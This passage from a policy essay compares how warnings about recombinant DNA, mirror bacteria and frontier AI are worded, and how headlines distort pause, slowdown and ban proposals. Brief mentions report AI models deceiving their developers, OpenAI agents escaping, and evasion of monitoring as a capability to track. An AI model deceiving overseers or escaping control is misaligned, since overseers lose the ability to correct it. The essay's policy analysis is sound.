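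The 38 scientists were just as specific about what should continue. They wanted no new restrictions on research into mirror-image molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs, and they wanted most work on building ordinary cells from scratch to go on. They could allow this work because chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so giving up the organism sacrifices little. Researchers can also look for the "compelling evidence" without building the organism, for example by testing how immune systems react to its molecules. Such tests would reveal less than a living bacterium would, but they make the condition less dependent on first building the thing in question than it might be for superintelligence.

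The J. Craig Venter Institute carried an announcement, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), whose headline made the request sound milder than it was by mentioning only the discussion. Scientific American correctly reported both the condition and the narrow target. Eighteen months later, Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, wrote that scientists were pushing "to ban or at least heavily restrict such research". His previous sentences cover both mirror-image building blocks and whole organisms, so a reader could easily think the drug research was a target too.

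The warning has met with wide agreement. According to Think Global Health, researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life "should not be created" unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group was known to be trying by July 2026, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The article also describes growing worry about the exempted research. In March 2026 a United Nations scientific advisory board noted that laboratories had already made enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, and that further progress could enable a wider range of people to try to make a mirror organism.

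If governments now restrict some of that work, critics could say that a narrow request has grown, as they had feared. Adamala and her colleagues did say in advance that the measures would need regular review as new routes opened up, but they did not say who should carry out the review or judge the evidence. The restriction still depends largely on self-restraint, which the writers in Think Global Health consider insufficient. Officials are only beginning to consider it. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) was written for advisers who might be new to the idea.

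### What AI lacks

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable editing | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to hold back? | Molecular biologists, mostly on public grants | Laboratories and fertility clinics | The few groups with the skills | A handful of rival companies, at first |
| From what? | Two types of experiment | Creating a child from edited cells | Building the organism or its complete parts | No agreed line |
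| Who can lift the restriction? | The NIH, after the 1975 meeting | Each government | Nobody named | Nobody yet |
| How much money is at stake? | Little in 1974 | Little in 2019 | Very little | A great deal |

AI most resembles biology in how few people would have to hold back, since few companies can afford the largest training runs. But Berg could write to his colleagues in a journal they all read, and then invite many of the leading ones to a single meeting at Asilomar. A misleading headline made little difference to them. Rival AI companies would probably need governments' help to slow down together, so a request to the companies also has to persuade legislators and voters, many of whom will see only the headline. Critics have long complained, though, that by keeping the discussion among themselves, the scientists at Asilomar left out everyone else the technology might affect.

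The lack of a specific experiment to stop is more serious. A biologist in 1974 could tell whether the moratorium covered a planned experiment, but the 2023 pause letter gave AI developers no such test. A threshold of computing power would provide one, but it would not separate the danger from the benefit. Chemists can make a mirror drug without making a mirror bacterium, whereas a single training run may make a model better at both medical assistance and hacking. People are therefore partly right to hear a request to stop the run as a request to give up the medical benefit.

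AI also has no equivalent of the NIH, which paid for the research, wrote the rules and could loosen them. Berg's readers had good reason to believe the deferral would end, because they knew which agency would end it. A new government department could fill this role for AI, as Sanders and Casar propose, but it would have to control companies that don't depend on its grants.

Money may be the hardest difference between biology and AI to overcome. Recombinant DNA researchers agreed to stop before most of them had investors, while the leading AI companies would be pausing the product they depend on for income. Commercial pressure soon affected biology too. In 1976, the same year as the guidelines, Boyer helped to found Genentech, a company that would use gene splicing to make drugs. Yi reports that researchers at Boyer's university broke the new rules during the commercial race to clone the gene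 for insulin.

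## Which wordings keep slowing, redirecting and banning apart?

The biologists of 1974 could name the experiments they wanted to stop. People who warn about AI have no such list, but since 2023 they have tried several more exact wordings, which cover more of the five questions than Joy's essay did. It is much less certain that audiences understand these wordings better. Nobody has tested them against each other, so the evidence is mostly a few headlines and replies.

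### Names for different pauses

In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander named the kinds of pause people had in mind in the 2023 debate. He listed a simple pause of about six months, a surgical pause just before the dangerous stage, a regulatory pause in which developers have to satisfy a regulator before they go ahead, and a total stop. These names add details that "pause" alone leaves out, such as when it starts, how long it lasts or who can end it.

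These are insiders' names, though. A legislator who hears "surgical pause" can tell that somebody has thought carefully about timing, but not what the timing is. The participants in the debate agreed that a successful pause would forbid the largest models, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and that smaller models would either be exempt or need approval from something like a drug regulator. They still disagreed about what "pause" meant, even though David Manheim had opened the debate with an essay intended to prevent that confusion.

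Both sides also sometimes call a pause a "ban". Alexander wrote that governments taking part in a pause would "ban" the largest models. Nora Belrose, defending her essay *AI pause will likely backfire* against critics, went in a few lines from a global "pause" to a "moratorium" and then to "such a ban". She knew which policy she was discussing, and her objection applies whichever word is used: a world government strong enough to enforce the policy might become a permanent tyranny. But someone who joined the conversation late could easily have thought that everyone was arguing about a ban.

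### If a model can do this, then that must be ready

An if-then commitment avoids the word "pause." Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the funder Open Philanthropy, explains the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place and delays its work if they aren't ready. For instance, if a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, its developer would delay work until it had a reliable way to stop users from getting that help.

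Karnofsky wanted to prepare for such dangers without slowing technology unnecessarily. A developer has to stop only if the capability appears before the safeguards are ready, and only until they are. The commitment therefore specifies what starts a delay, what ends it and what the time is for. It doesn't specify which capabilities matter, but *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) offers six candidates. Enforcement is the larger gap, because companies have mostly made these commitments voluntarily. Karnofsky now works on Anthropic's version, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

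*Retroactive if-then commitments*, a sympathetic forum post, puts the idea in considerably stronger terms, as a rule that development or deployment "must be halted" until the safeguards exist. The post then considers what triggers people would have chosen in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive its developers. Models have since done that, and nobody knows the right safeguards, so the post concludes that companies should pause now.

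That is a reasonable argument for a pause, but the post makes the halt its main point, whereas Karnofsky's version causes a delay only if the safeguards are late. The post also shows a weakness of if-then commitments. When the "then" half requires a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, the commitment becomes a pause with no foreseeable end, even if it sounded mild when the company signed it.

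### Testing AI like aircraft

In June 2026, three months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* regulating frontier AI much as the United States regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would go to a qualified outside tester. The tester would check it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or deter a model's release only if it posed an unacceptable risk of one of these four kinds, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

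The comparison with aircraft does much to distinguish regulation from a ban, because few people think safety inspectors want to end flying. Amodei also asked for faster approval of medicines that AI helps to discover, which makes it harder to accuse him of disliking technology. But engineers know fairly well what makes an aircraft safe, while testers of AI are still working that out. An aircraft also endangers passengers only when it flies, whereas a model that automates research could be dangerous while still in the laboratory, so a power to block its release might come too late.

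Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* kept the word "dangerous" in its headline, so even a hurried reader could see that the proposal wasn't to block all AI. Axios expected critics to say that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. It did not predict that they would mistake the proposal for a ban on AI. One article is weak evidence, but critics of the 22-word statement, which the heads of AI companies also signed, had voiced similar suspicions.

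Amodei added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules. People who expect every mild rule to lead to a stronger one will remember that sentence, and his next major request was stronger. But he had told them in advance, which is more honest than presenting testing as all he would ever want.

### A brake that nobody has to use yet

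Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it in an emergency. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Defying a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

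No company would have to stop anything on the day the bill became law. In an emergency, officials could reduce what a model can do, limit access to it, suspend its operation or, at the extreme, order a complete shutdown. Rep. Ted Lieu summarised this in an article as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". In a press release from Lieu's office, Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". Mark Beall, who runs a group that supports the bill, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast".

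The sponsors then named their bill after the most extreme of these measures. Reporters used the name, and some built their stories around it. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) opens with politicians who want to be able to order "the turning off" of AI tools that may threaten the public. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) did better by adding directly under its headline that officials could order a shutdown "in certain emergency situations". The conservative site Townhall removed that limit, and the headline of its *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (2026) goes on to warn that the government could shut down AI "on a whim".

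That is unfair to a bill with graded responses, but Townhall exploited a real uncertainty about what would trigger them. The July report on the bill's terms refers to systems that "could cause" catastrophic harm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the department could act when a deployed model causes such harm, which might be too late. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions models "that the government deems too dangerous", which gives officials far more discretion. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that lawmakers who want kill switches had left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would turn off and when. If readers can't easily find out what counts as an emergency, a critic can tell them that officials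 could call anything an emergency.

Several reports also wrongly presented the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as a reaction to the escape of OpenAI's agents. The draft is dated 13 July, and Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that this was before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Congress may seriously consider the bill in 2027, since Democrats won both houses in November. Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) notes that Trump had threatened to veto Democrats' legislation, although AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties partly agree.

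### Limits on how capable AI may become

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards to pass each one. But the two men didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

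Readers filled these gaps in opposite ways. Israel National News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) has an accurate headline, but its summary describes "limits on AI development", which would cover much more. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, called the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". Downes exaggerated, but readers can easily mistake a limit that has no number and will move later for no limit at all. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and quoting only the first half of that sentence can make them sound like Yudkowsky.

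They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, following a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Perplexity, which is closely related to "pretraining loss", measures how badly it predicts. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well.

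Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own scores, but he thought that loss had three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

- Loss misses whatever a model learns in the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.
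- Companies could evade the limit at almost no cost, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this stage is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly than loss does, but are harder to reduce to one number that every company calculates the same way. Loss has a milder form of this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores are hard to compare between companies because they change with a company's data and how it divides text into pieces, though he still considered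 the measure useful.

One estimate suggests that OpenAI's "limit" would be a slowdown. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models with the same perplexity and found that newer ones were still more capable. They improved about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was far from sure it would, particularly once companies had to put all their effort into the later stages. A legislator who votes for a "limit on capability" probably expects capability to stop at the limit, but under a perplexity cap it would keep rising.

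### Forbidding one kind of AI and building another

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to forbid systems that combine great intelligence, generality and autonomy, while developers carry on making narrower tools that people control. The subtitle mentions both how to "close the gates" to human-level general AI and superintelligence and what people should build instead, so even someone who reads only the title page can tell that he isn't asking for the end of AI.

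Aguirre was also unusually exact about scope. In one example, governments would limit a training run to 10^27 operations and a running system to 10^20 operations a second. The training limit is about 50 times the estimated training compute for GPT-4, and 100 times the threshold at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin. To close a loophole, he also counted a large model's training towards the total for any small model trained on its output.

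Aguirre chooses his words less carefully when he calls the first step in closing the gates a "Pause". In this step, the American government asks companies to cease and desist from any new run above the limit. Someone told about this step alone would expect the work to resume, but Aguirre presents it as the beginning of a lasting closure. People who suspect that "pause" is a polite word for the start of a ban could quote him.

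Evidence of how readers took the proposal is scattered. Gary Marcus preferred Aguirre's later "only if and when" wording to the Sanders-Casar ban, but he is one expert who follows these debates closely.

### One warning written five ways

Suppose someone drafts several versions of a warning about automated AI research, each beginning with "AI may soon improve itself faster than people can supervise." The second sentence of each version makes a different request, and the words that distinguish it from the others are in bold.

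| Request | Second sentence | What a hurried reader could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | "Governments should **pay for more research** on supervising it **while development continues**." | That the danger must be small, because the request is |
| Redirecting | "Developers should **finish the tools for supervision before** they automate more of this research, and **put the effort into other improvements** meanwhile." | That "before" means halting all work on AI |
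| Slowing | "Developers should **keep improving** their models, but **wait 60 days** before each new one works on its successor." | That she wants a single 60-day pause |
| Conditional pause | "**If** a model can do this research without people, its developer should stop training stronger ones **until** outside inspectors confirm that people can supervise it." | That she wants everyone to stop today |
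| Ban | "Governments should **forbid** AI that improves itself without human control, **with no planned end**, and **leave other AI alone**." | That she wants to forbid AI |

The redirecting version is the hardest to keep distinct from the other two. It is supposed to leave the overall pace alone, but if the supervision tools take ten years, automation has to wait ten years, and a critic who calls it a pause on automated research would have a point. The author could reduce the problem by saying how long she expects the tools to take.

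The meaning of a conditional pause depends almost entirely on the word "if". It helps to put the condition first, because a reporter who cuts the end of the sentence will still keep it. "Developers should stop training stronger models if ..." is worse, since its first six words make a complete and much more drastic demand. The ban is the easiest of the five to report correctly, because the headline "Scientist calls for AI ban" names the right action and omits only its scope.

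Readers can also misread the phrase "automated AI research", so none of the five sentences uses it. People in the field mean research that produces better AI. Other readers may think of AI doing medical research and conclude that the author wants to stop AI from looking for cancer drugs.

Real warnings are often less specific than any of the five requests in the table. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". This could introduce any of those requests, and without its last three words it resembles Casar's slogan "Ban RSI". Headlines can also leave out part of what a warning asks for. In Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*, slowing is the only remedy in the headline, but the article adds that the scientist, Pachocki, wanted governments and companies to cooperate more closely and adopt common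 safety standards. They could do both without slowing anyone down very much.

### The case for staying vague

The wide support for "pace" and for the 22-word statement suggests that fewer people will sign precise wording. Vague wording is sensible if the purpose is to show how many experts are worried, but legislators need a specific proposal to enact. An author who wants both broad support and legislation can publish a short statement for everyone and, on the same day, a page of details for those willing to sign it. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published its answers to common questions only after the first headlines had appeared.

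Details also give people more to argue about. After OpenAI named perplexity, much of the discussion was about perplexity. The list of "precursor" traits in the Sanders-Casar bill gave Del Schlangen his best argument against it. But these arguments were useful, because Schlangen found a provision that might outlaw existing models and Kaplan found a limit that would have stopped the wrong model. It is much better to find such problems before a law passes. Drafters can plan for numbers going out of date. Tom's Hardware reports that under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would annually revise the definitions of what the law covers.

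A more serious worry is that a mild, careful request makes a catastrophe sound manageable. Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky in an interview how far the world was from a rational response to superintelligent machines. Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of the matter "probably pretty close to a 0" on a scale of 0 to 10, and immediately added that he did not want to seem generally suspicious of technology. Someone reading a typical if-then commitment would not guess that the rating was so low. Nate Soares objected to the word "pace" for the same reason.

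Listeners infer the remedy from the danger, so an author who says that everyone may die and then asks for an audit will seem insincere or confused. She can still follow a strong warning with a modest request, as the usual reply goes, but she has to explain why an audit would help or why it should come first. If she doesn't believe an audit would be enough, she should say what would be.

Some opponents will ignore any qualifier. No wording of the Kill Switch Act would have pleased Townhall, and ITIF gave its Luddite Award to people who had signed a request for research. Qualifiers are still worth writing for everyone else. An undecided reader who sees the phrase "on a whim" can look up the bill and find the graded steps, but only if the sponsors put them there. Other opponents notice the qualifiers but expect politicians to remove them later. They need a reason to think the pause will end,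 such as a law that expires unless Congress renews it, because better wording won't persuade them.

### What has evidence behind it

Some findings do bear on word choice. In 2023, headlines about the pause letter often left out its limit on scope, even though the letter explicitly said it was not calling for a general pause. Survey respondents are less willing to "forbid" something than to "not allow" it, and they are less likely to choose a ban or a stop when offered a milder option. Jennifer Doudna disliked the word "moratorium" even for a proposal with a suggested end date, though she is only one reader.

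All of this evidence is about what people support or what newspapers print. It doesn't show that any of these wordings makes people better at stating what an author wants, so the following advice is reasonable but untested:

- Put the limit in the same clause as the verb. "Pause the largest training runs for six months" is harder to shorten badly than "pause AI", with the limits two paragraphs later.
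- Name something that would continue, preferably something readers already use.
- Name a bill after what it would do first. "Kill switch" attracts attention, but to the measure that its sponsors least want to use.
- Say what ends the restriction and who decides. If nothing ends it, call it a ban.

Authors who do want a ban should follow the last piece of advice too. When they call the first stage of a permanent ban a "pause", people who want only a six-month pause become harder to believe.
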